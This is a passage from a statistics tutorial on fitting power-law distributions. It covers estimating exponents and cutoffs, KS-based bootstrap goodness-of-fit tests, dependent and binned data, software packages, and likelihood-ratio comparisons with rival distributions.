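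The shortcut is also wrong at a cutoff of 1, but it errs in the other direction, giving about 2.02. It remains in use. *Estimating Power-Law Exponent with Edge Differential Privacy* (2026), which covers measuring a network's exponent while concealing individual links, describes it as generally good enough for most practical purposes. This is fair for nodes with six or more links, but researchers should use the exact version when a network's power law starts at one or two links.

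### Measurement error and wrong models

Maximum likelihood is precise because it uses every observation at full resolution, but this also makes it sensitive to small errors in the data. *Tunable robustness in power-law inference* (Lin and Newberry, 2023) shows that errors of ±0.2 in data running from 1 to 100 can shift the estimate of α − 1 by more than 10%. The errors matter because most observations lie near the lower cutoff. With an exponent of 2.5, half of them are below 1.6 times the cutoff, where 0.2 is a sizeable fraction of the value.

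Lin and Newberry think this explains some odd results in biology. For the diameters of blood vessels, airways and tree branches, fluid mechanics predicts an exponent α between 3 and 4, but maximum-likelihood estimates routinely land well outside that range, even on carefully measured data. Their remedy is to group the data into bins whose edges rise by a fixed ratio r, number the bins from zero, and apply maximum likelihood to the bin numbers. If the average bin number is m, the estimate is

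α̂ = 1 + log_r(1 + 1/m)

Bins with edges at 10, 20, 40 and so on hold 4, 3, 1, 1, 0 and 1 of the ten invented values. The average bin number, counting from 0, is 1.3, and the estimate is 1.82, with almost the same standard error as before. A small measurement error now changes the estimate only if it moves a value across an edge. Wider bins make this less likely but increase the standard error.

A bigger difficulty arises when the data don't follow a single power law. *Power-law Distributions in Information Science* (2010) argues that researchers should then use both maximum likelihood and a line fitted to a histogram with widening bins. Maximum likelihood mostly reflects the crowded region just above the cutoff, while the line fit weights every bin equally, including the sparse ones in the tail. If the two exponents differ by more than their errors, the curve may well be bending. In that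 case neither number is "the" exponent, and it would be better to change the range or the model than to pick one.

Maximum likelihood alone gives no such warning, because it returns an exponent for any data. Corral and Deluca point out that the observations enter the formula only through their geometric mean, so samples with the same size, geometric mean and cutoff give the same estimate. The geometric mean of the ten invented values is about 32.7. Ten observations all equal to 32.7 would also yield an exponent of 1.84 and a standard error of 0.27, although they clearly do not follow a power law. Corral and Deluca suggest "minimum unlikelihood estimation" as a better name for the method, and they follow the estimate with a separate test of whether the power law fits.

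## Choosing where the power law begins

The estimators above assume that the lower cutoff is known, but for real data it rarely is. As the shifted power law showed, a cutoff that is too low biases the estimated exponent, and one that is too high leaves too little data.

Clauset and colleagues measured how a cutoff that is too low or too high affects the estimated exponent. They used artificial data that follow a power law with exponent 2.5 above 100 and an exponential curve below it, and averaged the maximum-likelihood estimate over 5,000 samples of 2,500 values each. A cutoff of exactly 100 gave the right exponent. Lower cutoffs quickly made the estimate wrong, while higher ones made it drift slowly as fewer values remained in the sample. They conclude that a cutoff slightly too high would probably do little harm, but one too low could be a serious mistake.

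In those data the power law starts at a definite point. The shifted power law has no such point, so every cutoff leaves some bias. For a limiting exponent of 2.5 and 10,000 observations starting at zero, the errors work out as follows:

| Cutoff | Observations in the tail | Exponent the fit tends towards | Bias | Standard error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k | 3,536 | 2.01 | −0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
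| 9k | 316 | 2.41 | −0.09 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 99k | 10 | 2.49 | −0.01 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The combined error is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared standard error. It is smallest at a cutoff of around 10k, where the bias and standard error are about equal. A researcher with real data can calculate the standard error but not the bias, which depends on the unknown true distribution. The standard error alone can therefore mislead, as it does at the lowest cutoff in the table, where it is smallest but the estimate is worst.

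### By eye, by Hill plot and by fixed fraction

Many researchers look at a log-log plot and choose as the cutoff the point beyond which it seems straight. Another common method is the Hill plot, which shows the estimated exponent for every possible cutoff. The researcher takes the cutoff from a stretch where the estimate stays level.

Neighbouring estimates in a Hill plot share nearly all their observations, so the curve wanders like a random walk and can look level or sloping by chance. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026), a review of more than 40 methods, calls reading a Hill plot notoriously difficult. Automating the reading doesn't remove the problem. Belzile and Davison tried one published rule for finding the level stretch on summer rainfall in Padova from 1878 to 2016. The rule kept the 54 wettest days when it searched all the rainy days,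 but only 20 when they limited the search to the wettest 1,000.

Others avoid the judgement by fixing in advance how much of the data to keep. Clauset and colleagues report that in quantitative finance it is common to keep the largest tenth of the observations, or the largest √n out of n. Belzile and Davison consider any constant share inappropriate, because the share should shrink as the sample grows. For example, the top tenth of the shifted power law starts at about 3.6k whatever the sample size, and the exponent fitted there tends towards 2.30 instead of 2.5. With a million observations, the standard error would fall to 0.004, but the estimate would still be about 0.2 too low. The √n rule does keep a shrinking share, but it doesn't take into account how fast the data approach a power law.

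Handcock and Jones proposed a more principled method for whole numbers. They model all the data at once, with a power law above the cutoff and a separate probability for each whole number below it. Raising the cutoff adds parameters, which always improves the fit, so they subtract a penalty from the log-likelihood of half the natural logarithm of the number of observations for each parameter. They then choose the cutoff that maximizes this score, which is a Bayesian information criterion. With 10,000 observations, raising the cutoff by one is worthwhile only if it improves the log-likelihood by more than 4.6.

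Clauset and colleagues found that this criterion tends to set the cutoff too low. It adds a penalty for every whole number below the cutoff, which is too harsh because the values there often follow a simple curve that needs only a few parameters. It is also unclear how to apply the method to continuous data, where the number of parameters needed below the cutoff is not known.

### The KS distance

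Clauset, Shalizi and Newman recommend choosing the cutoff at which the tail and its fitted power law are most alike. They measure the difference with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, or KS distance:

D = max |S(x) − P(x)|, over all x ≥ x_min

Here S(x) is the fraction of the tail with values of at least x, and P(x) is the survival function of the fitted law. D is the largest vertical gap between the two curves.

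The ten invented values from the previous section, with a cutoff of 10, gave an exponent of 1.84. At x = 11, the smallest value, all ten observations are at least that large, so S is 1. The fitted law gives (11/10)^(−0.84), or 0.923. The gap between them is the largest at any point, so D = 0.077.

To see the rule at work, suppose the data also contained ten smaller values:

2, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9

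These bunch together in a way that a power law would not produce. Three candidate cutoffs give:

| Cutoff | Observations in the tail | Estimated exponent | Standard error | KS distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 1.52 | 0.12 | 0.285 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.84 | 0.27 | 0.077 |
| 30 | 4 | 1.86 | 0.43 | 0.173 |

The distance D is smallest with a cutoff of 10. It is large at 2 because the data don't have the shape of a power law, and large at 30 because four observations make a very jagged curve, even though the exponent has hardly changed. In practice, a computer fits the exponent with each distinct value in the data as the cutoff and keeps the cutoff with the smallest D.

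The argument for the rule is that D increases whether the cutoff is too low or too high. Clauset and colleagues add that most observations in skewed data lie just above the cutoff, so D is especially sensitive to departures from the power law there.

### Tests on artificial data

Clauset and colleagues tested the rule on samples of 50,000 observations, again drawn from a power law with an exponential below it. The slope is continuous where the two meet, which makes the cutoff hard to find. The rule estimated the cutoff well, though slightly high for continuous data, when the power-law part had at least about 1,000 observations. A sharper break would presumably require fewer. Many published data sets have far fewer than 1,000 observations in the tail.

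They also tried other measures of distance. The KS distance is not very sensitive at the two ends of the range, where both curves must approach 1 or 0. Neither reweighting it to correct this nor using the related Kuiper statistic made much difference. The Anderson-Darling statistic, which gives the ends more weight, produced cutoffs that were too high by a factor of ten or more, which would discard nearly all of the tail.

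To measure how uncertain the cutoff is, they recommend a bootstrap. The researcher draws n values at random from the n observations, allowing repeats, and runs the whole procedure on the new sample. After about 1,000 repetitions, the standard deviations of the resulting cutoffs and exponents estimate the uncertainty of each. The full distribution of cutoffs is also worth checking, because two distant cutoffs can have almost the same KS distance, as in the Bitcoin data described later. The results can then fall into two separate groups, which a standard deviation doesn't show.

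### Disagreement over the rule

One rule chooses the cutoff that minimizes D, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the data and the fitted power law. Corral and Deluca object that this rule is not guaranteed to find where the power law begins. For data that follow the law, D shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of observations in the tail. Lowering the cutoff below the true start therefore reduces D by adding observations, but also increases it by adding data that don't follow the law. The rule works only if the increase is larger than the reduction. In simulations they cite, it was not, so the rule put the cutoff well below the true start and the goodness-of-fit test then rejected a true power law. They also found that when they extended the rule to estimate an upper cutoff, the estimate was highly unstable.

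Their alternative tests every candidate cutoff separately. For each one, they fit the exponent and compute a p-value by comparing the data's KS distance with those of samples simulated from the fitted law. They choose the lowest cutoff with a p-value above a set level, for which they suggest 0.20 instead of the usual 0.05. If the law may also have an upper cutoff, they test many pairs of limits and, among those that pass, choose either the pair that contains the most data or the one with the largest ratio of upper to lower limit.

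This method can instead set the cutoff too low, because small departures from a power law are hard to detect and the test can keep passing below the region where the law holds. Hill suggested a similar approach in 1975, adding observations until the model clearly failed. Belzile and Davison report that it typically keeps too many observations because the departure is so gradual. At a significance level of 0.20, a true power law also fails the test at any given cutoff about one time in five.

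### What mathematicians have proved

Clauset and colleagues left open whether their rule provably works. In *Consistency of the PLFit estimator for power-law data*, Bhattacharya, Chen and colleagues (2020) proved that, for continuous data with regularly varying tails, the estimated exponent converges to the true one as the sample grows. This broad class of data includes the shifted power law. They did this mainly by showing that the number of observations the rule keeps grows without limit while their share of the sample shrinks to zero. This argument doesn't cover data that follow an exact power law above some point, so they gave a separate proof for that case.

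Their proof does not cover whole-number data, such as counts of words, citations or network links. They suggest adding a random number between 0 and 1 to each observation, which makes the data continuous without changing the limiting exponent. The result also does not show how large the error is in a sample of a given size.

*On a minimum distance procedure for threshold selection in tail analysis* (Drees, Janßen and colleagues, 2018) studies the size of the error, first for data that follow an exact power law throughout, where the best choice is to keep every observation. The rule keeps at least 90% of them in about three-fifths of samples, but fewer than three-quarters in about a quarter of samples and fewer than half in 8.4%. This is because a smaller tail sometimes matches its fitted law more closely by chance than the full sample does.

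As a result, the variance of the estimated exponent is about 88% larger than it would be with all the data, and the typical error is about 37% larger. Discarding almost half the sample at random would increase the error by about as much. Very large errors are also more common than they would be under a bell curve. The standard 95% interval, which treats the cutoff as known in advance, misses the true exponent more than 8% of the time in samples of 100 and 1,000.

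For data that follow an exact power law only above a break, Drees and colleagues found that the rule's errors were about 30% larger than those with the best fixed tail size. The rule often sets the cutoff too high when the slope changes abruptly, but it usually detects a smooth change late and sets the cutoff too low. This may explain why Corral and Deluca saw cutoffs that were too low while Drees and colleagues stress cutoffs that are too high.

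The rule also had mixed results on networks. Drees and colleagues simulated 10,000 networks of about a million links each, using a preferential-attachment model with settings estimated from real networks. With settings from pages on the Chinese site Baidu, the rule's typical error was only 6.8% above the minimum, because a wide range of cutoffs worked almost equally well. With settings from Facebook wall posts, it was 50% above the minimum. The rule kept an average of 1,857 nodes in the tail of the Facebook networks, when the best tail had 523.

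Other methods don't reliably do better than the KS rule. In Belzile and Davison's simulations no method was best for every distribution, and some failed to return an answer. On the Padova rainfall data, methods built on the Hill estimator kept from 1 to 665 of the 3,311 rainy days, while the KS rule kept 167. Estimates of the rainfall total that summers would exceed once in a hundred years, on average, ranged from 48 to 348 mm, and the KS rule gave 146 mm. Methods that fit a more flexible tail distribution also chose very different cutoffs, from 13.6 to 53.1 mm, yet their hundred-year estimates all fell between 108 and 125 mm. So the choice of cutoff need not affect the estimate much, but with a pure power-law tail it can affect it a great deal. Belzile and Davison argue that in most cases the data change gradually from the bulk to the tail, so there is no correct cutoff.

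### Whole numbers and ties

Wang (2026), in *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits*, analyzed the KS rule for data on node degrees, the number of links each node in a network has. The version analyzed treats degrees as continuous, fits the k nodes with the most links and uses the degree of the next node as the cutoff. Many nodes can share that degree, so the k fitted nodes may include only some of them.

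The tied nodes included in the fit change the estimate, even though they carry no new information about the tail. Each one is exactly at the cutoff, so it adds zero to the sum of logarithms but one to the count. The survival exponent (α − 1) is the count divided by that sum, so it rises with every tied node included. Suppose 100 nodes have more than 10 links and 18 have exactly 10. If the first 100 give α = 2.80, including 17 of the tied nodes raises the estimate to 3.11. The cutoff is 10 in both cases, but the estimate has moved from below 3, where the variance is infinite, to above 3, where it is finite.

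Wang applied the rule to 3,440 degree sequences from the network collection at the centre of a later dispute. In 9.9% of the fits, the estimated exponent was below 3 at one end of the selected tie and above 3 at the other. The figure is 8.2% if each network is given equal weight, since some contribute several sequences. In 64.9% of the fits, the estimate changed across the tie by more than its nominal standard error.

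Adding a correction to the average logarithm removes most of the effect. The correction is the fraction of the tie included in the fit, divided by the cutoff, and it lowered the share of fits that crossed the boundary from 9.9% to 5.1%. A whole-number likelihood avoids the problem by keeping each tie intact, but it doesn't settle the answer either. The whole-number and continuous fits put the exponent on opposite sides of 3 in 10.6% of the sequences, and the whole-number fit's tail typically contained 3.7 times as many nodes.

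A deeper problem remains once the ties are dealt with. Write a for the survival exponent, α − 1. In the network models that Wang analysed, the bias at a cutoff of d links is proportional to 1/d. It comes from the gaps between whole numbers and from the slow approach of the degrees to a power law. The sampling error is proportional to 1/√k. The number of nodes above d is proportional to n · d^(−a), so d is proportional to (n/k)^(1/a). The two errors are the same size when

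(k/n)^(1/a) = k^(−1/2), which gives k = n^(2/(a + 2))

Wang proved how k, the number of nodes the KS rule keeps in the tail, grows with the total number of nodes n. It grows as n to the power 0.57 when α is 2.5, and as the square root of n when α is 3. When α is 3, a network with 100 times as many nodes has only 10 times as many in its tail. The bias and the sampling error shrink at the same rate, so the estimate converges to the true exponent, but the bias never becomes negligible compared with the error bar.

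The standard 95% intervals can be badly wrong even for large networks. Wang simulated preferential attachment with four links per new node and a true exponent of α = 4. The intervals contained the true exponent in 51.7% of networks with 10,000 nodes and 57.6% of those with a million, while their median width fell from 0.745 to 0.321. For exponents of 3 or below in the same model, the intervals were too wide and contained the true exponent more than 98% of the time, because degrees in a growing network vary less than independent observations would.

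Wang derived corrected intervals that have the right coverage in the limit, provided the network grew by preferential attachment and the number of links per new node is known. For networks of a million nodes with α = 3.5 and α = 4, a refined version covered the true value 93.5% and 92.3% of the time. The proof of how many nodes the rule keeps also applies to a model without growth, in which nodes receive random weights and heavier pairs link more often, but Wang did not prove a coverage result for that model. The growth rule of a real network is rarely known, and the wrong correction can make predictions worse. When Wang changed the distribution of the weights, the correction still improved the estimated exponents overall, but for two of the three altered distributions it worsened predictions of how well the network would survive losing links, by 5.0% and 8.9%.

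### What to report

An exponent is hard to interpret without its cutoff, so a paper should report the cutoff and its bootstrap uncertainty, the number of observations in the tail, and the fraction of the data they represent. A power law fitted to a tail of 200 observations describes two-thirds of a sample of 300 but only 0.02% of a sample of a million.

The paper should also give the exponent at several cutoffs chosen in advance, for example at every doubling across the plausible range. The usual standard error is valid at each cutoff because the data did not influence the choice. If the exponent changes by more than sampling error would explain, the tail is probably still curving, or the power law is the wrong model. For whole numbers, Wang adds the fraction of the tie included and the ratio of √k to the cutoff. A ratio near or above 1 means the gaps between whole numbers matter about as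 much as sampling error.

The fitted exponent can depend heavily on which tails the search includes, as in a network of co-authors in theoretical high-energy physics. When Wang used the KS rule to search every possible tail, the best fit kept 58 of the 9,875 nodes and had an exponent of 7.05. Restricting the search to tails of 162 to 646 nodes gave a tail of 579 nodes and an exponent of 4.02.

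## Testing whether the power law fits

Maximum likelihood and the KS rule return an exponent and a cutoff for any data, so neither can show that a power law is the wrong model. The rule also gives the KS distance D between the tail and the fitted law. Even data from a true power law lie some distance from the fitted curve, so a goodness-of-fit test checks whether the observed D is larger than chance alone would usually produce.

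### The bootstrap test

Clauset and colleagues answer this by simulation:

1. Fit the power law to the data. This gives a cutoff, an exponent and a distance D.
2. Build a synthetic data set of the same size. Draw each value from the fitted power law with a probability equal to the tail's share of the data. Otherwise, copy a randomly chosen observation from below the cutoff.
3. Fit the synthetic set from scratch, choosing a new cutoff and a new exponent.
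4. Measure the KS distance between the synthetic set and its own fit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times. The p-value is the share of synthetic sets whose distance is larger than D.

Statisticians call this a semiparametric bootstrap, because a formula generates the tail and the rest is resampled from the data. For example, the twenty invented values in the previous section gave a cutoff of 10, an exponent of 1.84 and a D of 0.077. Half of them are in the tail, so each synthetic value has a 50% chance of coming from the power law. If it does, the computer picks a random number u between 0 and 1 and sets the value to 10 · u^(−1/0.84), which is about 23 when u is 0.5. Otherwise it copies one of the ten values below 10. With these copies included, the cutoff search in step 3 can go wrong in the same ways as on the real data.

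A p-value estimated from m synthetic data sets has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/m), which is largest when p is one half, where it equals 1/(2√m). Keeping the error within ε for any p therefore requires m = ¼ε⁻², the rule that Clauset and colleagues recommend. For an error of 0.01, or about two decimal places, m is 2,500. Near a p-value of 0.1, the error is about 0.006 with 2,500 sets. With 100 sets it is 0.03, which is too large to tell 0.08 from 0.12.

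### Why each synthetic set needs its own fit

A sample tends to lie closer to the power law fitted to it than to the law that generated it, because fitting adjusts the curve to that particular sample. For example, if a sample happens to contain several unusually large values, the fitted exponent falls to match them. Step 1 measured the real data against their own fit, so each synthetic set should be measured against its own fit too. If a researcher measured the synthetic sets against the original fitted law instead, their distances would be too large, the p-value would be too high, and the test would more often fail to reject data that don't follow a power law.

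The cutoff also has to be re-estimated for each synthetic set, because the KS rule chose it for having the smallest D among many candidates. Virkar and Clauset (2014) warn in *Power-law distributions in binned empirical data* that reusing the original cutoff for the synthetic sets biases the p-value.

Ignoring the fit can cause a large error. The standard KS tables are for a distribution that was fully specified before seeing the data. In large samples of n observations, their 5% critical value, the distance exceeded by 5% of samples drawn from that distribution, is about 1.36/√n. For an exponential distribution with a fitted mean, the 5% value is only about 1.06/√n, and just 1% of samples drawn from the distribution exceed 1.25/√n. A test using the standard table would therefore reject a true law less than 1% of the time instead of 5%, and it would fail to reject more false ones. Goldstein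 and colleagues point out that Pao and Nicholls overlooked this problem when they applied the KS test to power laws in the 1980s.

### A shortcut for a fixed cutoff

A researcher who fixes the cutoff in advance can use a table of critical values instead of running a simulation. If x follows a power law above x_min, then ln(x/x_min) follows an exponential distribution. Taking logarithms preserves the order of the observations and therefore the KS distance, so testing a power law with a fitted exponent is the same as testing an exponential with a fitted mean.

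Lilliefors published a table for that test in 1969, based on simulations. It works for every exponent because exponentials with different means differ only in their units. The table does depend on the sample size and on the type of distribution, as Evans, Drew and Leemis (2008), in *The Distribution of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov, Cramer–von Mises, and Anderson–Darling Test Statistics*, explain. Lilliefors's values appear in a file of the Python library statsmodels that Perktold (2011) created and Kimmel updated in 2017. For ten observations they are:

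| Share of true samples that exceed the distance | Distance |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.263 |
| 10% | 0.295 |
| 5% | 0.325 |
| 1% | 0.380 |

The ten invented tail values have a D of 0.077, so if the cutoff of 10 was fixed in advance, the test doesn't reject the power law at any of these levels. But the fit is suspiciously close. Each observation lowers the data's survival function by 0.1, so any smooth curve must be at least 0.05 away from it somewhere. Fewer than one in 100,000 samples of ten values drawn from a true power law would have a D of 0.077 or less after fitting, which is a sign that the values were made up.

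Ten observations are enough to detect a very poor fit. Ten values all equal to 32.7 gave the same exponent as the invented sample, but their D is 0.63, far above the 1% critical value.

Lilliefors's table doesn't apply to whole-number data with a low cutoff. Goldstein and colleagues simulated a separate table for whole numbers starting at 1. Its 10% critical value for ten observations is 0.177, compared with 0.295 in Lilliefors's table. Lilliefors's critical values are also too high when the researcher chose the cutoff by minimizing D, so that case needs the full bootstrap.

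### Reading the p-value

The recipe's threshold of 0.1 is stricter than the familiar 0.05, because here researchers usually hope to keep the model they are testing.

Clauset and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.1 because, they say, 0.05 would let through distributions with only a very small chance of following a power law. That treats p as the probability that the law is true, the reading that Wasserstein and Lazar warn against. Error rates are a better justification. A threshold of 0.1 rejects one true power law in ten, twice as many as 0.05, but it also rejects more false ones. Clauset and colleagues accept that the right balance depends on the circumstances.

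If the power law is true, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. When Virkar and Clauset simulated true power laws, the average p was 0.5, as expected. A p-value of 0.9 therefore doesn't make a law three times as credible as a p-value of 0.3. A false power law can also get a high p-value if another distribution has almost the same shape over the observed range or if the sample is too small to show the difference.

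### Small samples

Clauset and colleagues drew samples from a power law with exponent 2.5, a lognormal with μ = 0.3 and σ = 2, and an exponential with a decay rate of 0.125, all starting at 15. With 100 observations or fewer, the average p-value was above 0.1 for all three, so the test could not rule out a power law for any of them. With larger samples, the p-values for the lognormal and the exponential fell towards zero.

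A rough calculation shows how many observations the test needs. Each false distribution has a best-fitting power law, and the largest gap between the two survival functions stays the same however much data the researcher collects. The distance that chance can explain keeps shrinking. With a fixed cutoff, the 10% critical value is about 0.96/√n for n observations in the tail. Setting this equal to the gap and solving for n gives the approximate sample size at which the test starts to reject:

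| True distribution | Gap from its best-fitting power law | Tail observations needed to reject |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, rate 0.125, above 15 | 0.070 | 190 |
| Lognormal, μ = 0.3, σ = 2, above 15 | 0.040 | 580 |
| Shifted power law, limiting exponent 2.5, above 9k | 0.008 | 14,000 |
| Shifted power law, limiting exponent 2.5, above 99k | 0.0008 | 1,600,000 |

The lognormal is hard to reject because only about 8% of its values above 15 are also above 150, so most of the sample lies within a factor of ten, where the curve hardly bends. The counts in the table are for the tail alone. Only 11% of values from the full lognormal exceed 15, so 580 tail observations would require a total sample of about 5,000. A higher cutoff would require even more data.

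By a rule of thumb, fifty observations are enough to estimate an exponent, but they are far too few to test whether a power law fits. A p-value of 0.4 for a tail of 60 observations shows only that the data are not grossly inconsistent with a power law.

### Very large samples

The last two rows of the table show the opposite difficulty, that with enough data the test can reject a power law that is a good approximation. Above 9k, the slope of the shifted power law is within 10% of its limit, which many researchers would consider close enough. In a sample of 10,000 observations, about 316 lie above that point, and the test would usually accept the power law. In a sample of a million from the same distribution, about 32,000 lie above it, and the test would usually reject the power law.

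Alstott and colleagues conclude that the bootstrap goodness-of-fit test is often the wrong tool. Real data always contain some noise or imperfection, so with enough data every theoretical distribution will fail the test. They think researchers should ask whether the power law describes the data better than other distributions do. This is a fair criticism of using the test as a pass or fail. But a comparison only ranks the candidates, and the goodness-of-fit test can show when all of them fit poorly.

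For large samples, it helps to report D along with p. A D of 0.008 means that the fitted law's prediction for the share of the tail above any given size is off by at most 0.8 percentage points. That is accurate enough for many purposes, even if p is zero. A small D is less informative about rare events, because a small absolute gap in the far tail can be a large proportional error. For example, the power law fitted above 9k, with an exponent of 2.41, predicts about 1.6 times as many values above a thousand times the cutoff as the true distribution produces.

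Searching for the cutoff can reduce the problem, because the KS rule can give a higher cutoff where the gap is smaller. The power law then covers a smaller share of the data.

### Dependent observations

The test assumes that observations are independent, because the likelihood formula multiplies their densities and step 2 of the bootstrap draws each synthetic value independently. In many real data sets, observations are not independent. For example, a large earthquake sets off aftershocks, so the sizes of successive earthquakes are related. Gerlach and Altmann (2019), in *Testing statistical laws in complex systems*, point out that the test therefore checks both whether the data follow the law and whether the observations are independent. A rejection may mean only that the observations are dependent.

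Correlation between observations can make the test reject a power law that is true. One demonstration used artificial whole numbers between 1 and 1,000 that followed a power law with exponent 1.5, but each number depended on the one before. In a series of 100,000 values, the correlation took 407 steps to disappear, so the series was equivalent to only about 245 independent observations. Its distance from the fitted law was much larger than for 100,000 independent values, and the test rejected the true law almost every time.

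Gerlach and Altmann shuffle the data to destroy the correlation, then run the test on random subsamples of different sizes. They estimate how many steps apart two observations must be to count as independent, divide the length of the series by that number, and use the test result for a subsample of the resulting size. On the artificial series, this lowered the rejection rate to 5%, the correct rate for a threshold of 0.05.

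The method is useful even when the researcher doesn't know exactly how long the correlation lasts. Gerlach and Altmann applied it to 59,555 earthquakes of magnitude 2 or more in Southern California between 1981 and 2010. The test rejected the Gutenberg-Richter law much more often once subsamples reached about 1,000 events. Rejecting the law therefore requires assuming that earthquakes about 100 events (roughly 20 days) apart are independent. But Gerlach and Altmann estimated that the correlation lasts 791 events, and concluded that the law could not be rejected.

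That conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because dividing 59,555 by 791 leaves about 75 observations, and the earlier table suggests that this is too few even to distinguish an exponential from a power law. The method protects against false rejections but makes real departures from the power law harder to detect. Gerlach and Altmann themselves say that failing to reject a law never confirms it.

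Their other three cases had mixed results. They could not reject a stretched exponential for the gaps between occurrences of "the" in *Moby-Dick*, and the result for Zipf's law in *Ulysses* was uncertain. They rejected the power law for the links between the independently run networks that make up the Internet, even after allowing for correlation. This rejection depends on how they turned the network into a sequence, since its links have no natural order.

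Dependence can also make the test too lenient. In Wang's simulations of growing networks, the numbers of links varied less than independent observations would, so such data could lie closer to a fitted law than the synthetic data sets do. When the dependence comes in known groups, such as payments within one Bitcoin transaction, a researcher can resample whole groups instead of single observations.

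### Binned data

Sometimes a researcher has only the number of observations in each size range, for example from an old histogram. Virkar and Clauset adapted the bootstrap to such data. They fit the power law to the bin counts, starting from the bin that minimizes the KS distance, and draw synthetic values as before. They then sort these values into the same bins as the real data and refit.

Sorting the synthetic values into the same bins as the data matters because binning makes D smaller. The ten invented values gave an exponent of 1.82 when binned earlier with edges at 10, 20, 40 and so on. Measured only at these edges, D is 0.042, compared with 0.077 for the raw values. That is below 0.05, the smallest D possible for ten unbinned values, so Lilliefors's table no longer applies. Virkar and Clauset also advise against the chi-squared test, a common choice for binned data, because it needs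 a minimum expected count in each bin and is less likely to detect a false power law.

Binning also removes information that the test needs. Virkar and Clauset used the same lognormal but started the power-law fit at 16. The average p-value stayed above 0.1 for samples of up to about 300, and rejecting the power law took more data when the bins were wider.

The test's ability to detect a poor fit depends on the number of bins above the cutoff as well as the number of observations. If there are only two bins, the data contain a single proportion, and a power law can match it exactly by adjusting its exponent. D is then zero, and the test can't reject the power law even with a million observations. A p-value for binned data should therefore be reported with the number of bins in the fitted range.

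### Software

Researchers who use the Python package powerlaw may never see this bootstrap test. In a 2013 reply to *Goodness of fit*, a question on the package's mailing list (Singer, 2013), Alstott explained that the package left it out because it was often unnecessary, insufficient on its own, and slow. If one fit takes 10 seconds, fitting 1,000 synthetic sets takes nearly three hours, and 2,500 takes about seven. Alstott also worried that people would stop once they had a p-value and never consider other distributions. The package is now at version 2.0.0, and its project page describes fits and comparisons between distributions but lists no bootstrap p-value.

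Other packages do include the test. *The poweRlaw package* (Gillespie, 2024) describes R software that estimates the cutoff by the KS rule and computes the p-value with its `bootstrap_p` function. Because "poweRlaw" and "powerlaw" differ only in a capital letter, a paper that says it used "powerlaw" may not make clear whether its authors tested the fit. *Power-law Distribution Fitting*, the documentation for the Python package plfit, describes a `test_pl` function and warns that a high p-value does not guarantee a power law. For a cutoff fixed in advance, a researcher can apply the exponential version of Lilliefors's test in statsmodels to ln(x/x_min). Its current table is based on 10 million simulations.

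A paper should also name the software version used. According to the poweRlaw release notes, version 0.60.3 fixed an incorrect p-value from `bootstrap_p`.

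## Comparing the power law with its rivals

A power law can pass the goodness-of-fit test even when a lognormal or a stretched exponential fits the same tail better. Running the bootstrap test on each rival can show which ones fail, but Clauset and colleagues recommend an easier method, which compares how probable the observed tail is under each fitted distribution.

### The log likelihood ratio and Vuong's p-value

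The comparison uses the log likelihood ratio

R = Σ [ln p₁(x_i) − ln p₂(x_i)]

where p₁ is the density of the fitted power law and p₂ is the density of the fitted rival. The sum runs over the n observations in the tail. R is positive if the power law makes the data more probable and negative if the rival does.

The ten invented values from earlier lie on average 60 above the cutoff of 10, so the best-fitting exponential has a decay rate of 1/60. The log-likelihood is −46.6 for the power law and −50.9 for the exponential. This gives an R of 4.4, so the data are about 80 times as probable under the power law as under the exponential.

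Chance could produce some of that advantage. Vuong (1989), in *Likelihood ratio tests for model selection and non-nested hypotheses*, worked out how much. Each observation adds one term to R. If the observations are independent, R varies from sample to sample in a roughly Gaussian way, with a standard deviation of σ√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the individual terms. If the two distributions really fit equally well, the probability of a ratio at least as far from zero as the observed one is

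p = erfc(|R| / (σ√(2n)))

where erfc is the complementary error function, which gives the area in the tails of a Gaussian. In the example σ is 0.87, so R is 1.6 standard deviations from zero and p is 0.11. Clauset and colleagues trust the sign of R only if p is below 0.1, so by their rule the ten values don't settle the matter, even though a factor of 80 sounds decisive. (With ten observations the Gaussian approximation is crude anyway.)

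In this comparison, a small p-value means that one distribution fits significantly better than the other, whereas in the goodness-of-fit test it counted against the power law. A large p-value means that the data can't show which one fits better. For example, *Fitting heavy tailed distributions* (2014) compares a power law with a lognormal for the word counts in *Moby-Dick* and gets a p-value of 0.682.

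More data help distinguish two distributions if one is closer to the truth. *Distinguishing subsampled power laws from other heavy-tailed distributions* (2024) shows that the normalised ratio R/(σ√n) then grows in proportion to √n, so four times as many observations double it.

### What a win shows

Vuong's test starts from the hypothesis that two models are equally close to the true distribution. A model is closer if it loses less log-likelihood per observation, on average, compared with the true distribution. Both models can be bad whether or not the test finds a significant difference between them. *J- and MJ-Type Tests for Non-Nested Parametric Survival Models* (2026) therefore stresses that the test can't reveal that every candidate is wrong. The goodness-of-fit test is still necessary because a significant result shows only that one model fits better than the other.

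Clauset and colleagues checked how often the comparison picks the wrong distribution. They drew samples from a power law with an exponent of 2.5 and from a lognormal with μ = 0.3 and σ = 2, with 1,000 samples at each size, and estimated the cutoff separately for each sample. Using only the sign of R, they misclassified a large share of moderate-sized samples. When they also required a p-value below 0.05, the share fell to a few in a thousand. Much of that improvement comes from leaving samples undecided, which doesn't count as an error.

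### When one model contains the other

A power law with an exponential cutoff becomes a pure power law when the decay rate λ is zero, so the pure power law is nested within it. The best fit with a cutoff is therefore never worse than the best fit without one, and R is never positive.

Vuong's formula fails when a pure power law is compared with one that has a cutoff, if the pure power law is true. As the sample grows, the two best fits converge, and R no longer behaves like a Gaussian variable with standard deviation σ√n. The standard replacement uses the fact that 2|R| then follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, the distribution of a squared standard Gaussian variable. The p-value is below 0.1 when |R| exceeds 1.35. A small p-value rules out the pure power law in favour of the cutoff, and a large one means that the data give no evidence that a cutoff is needed.

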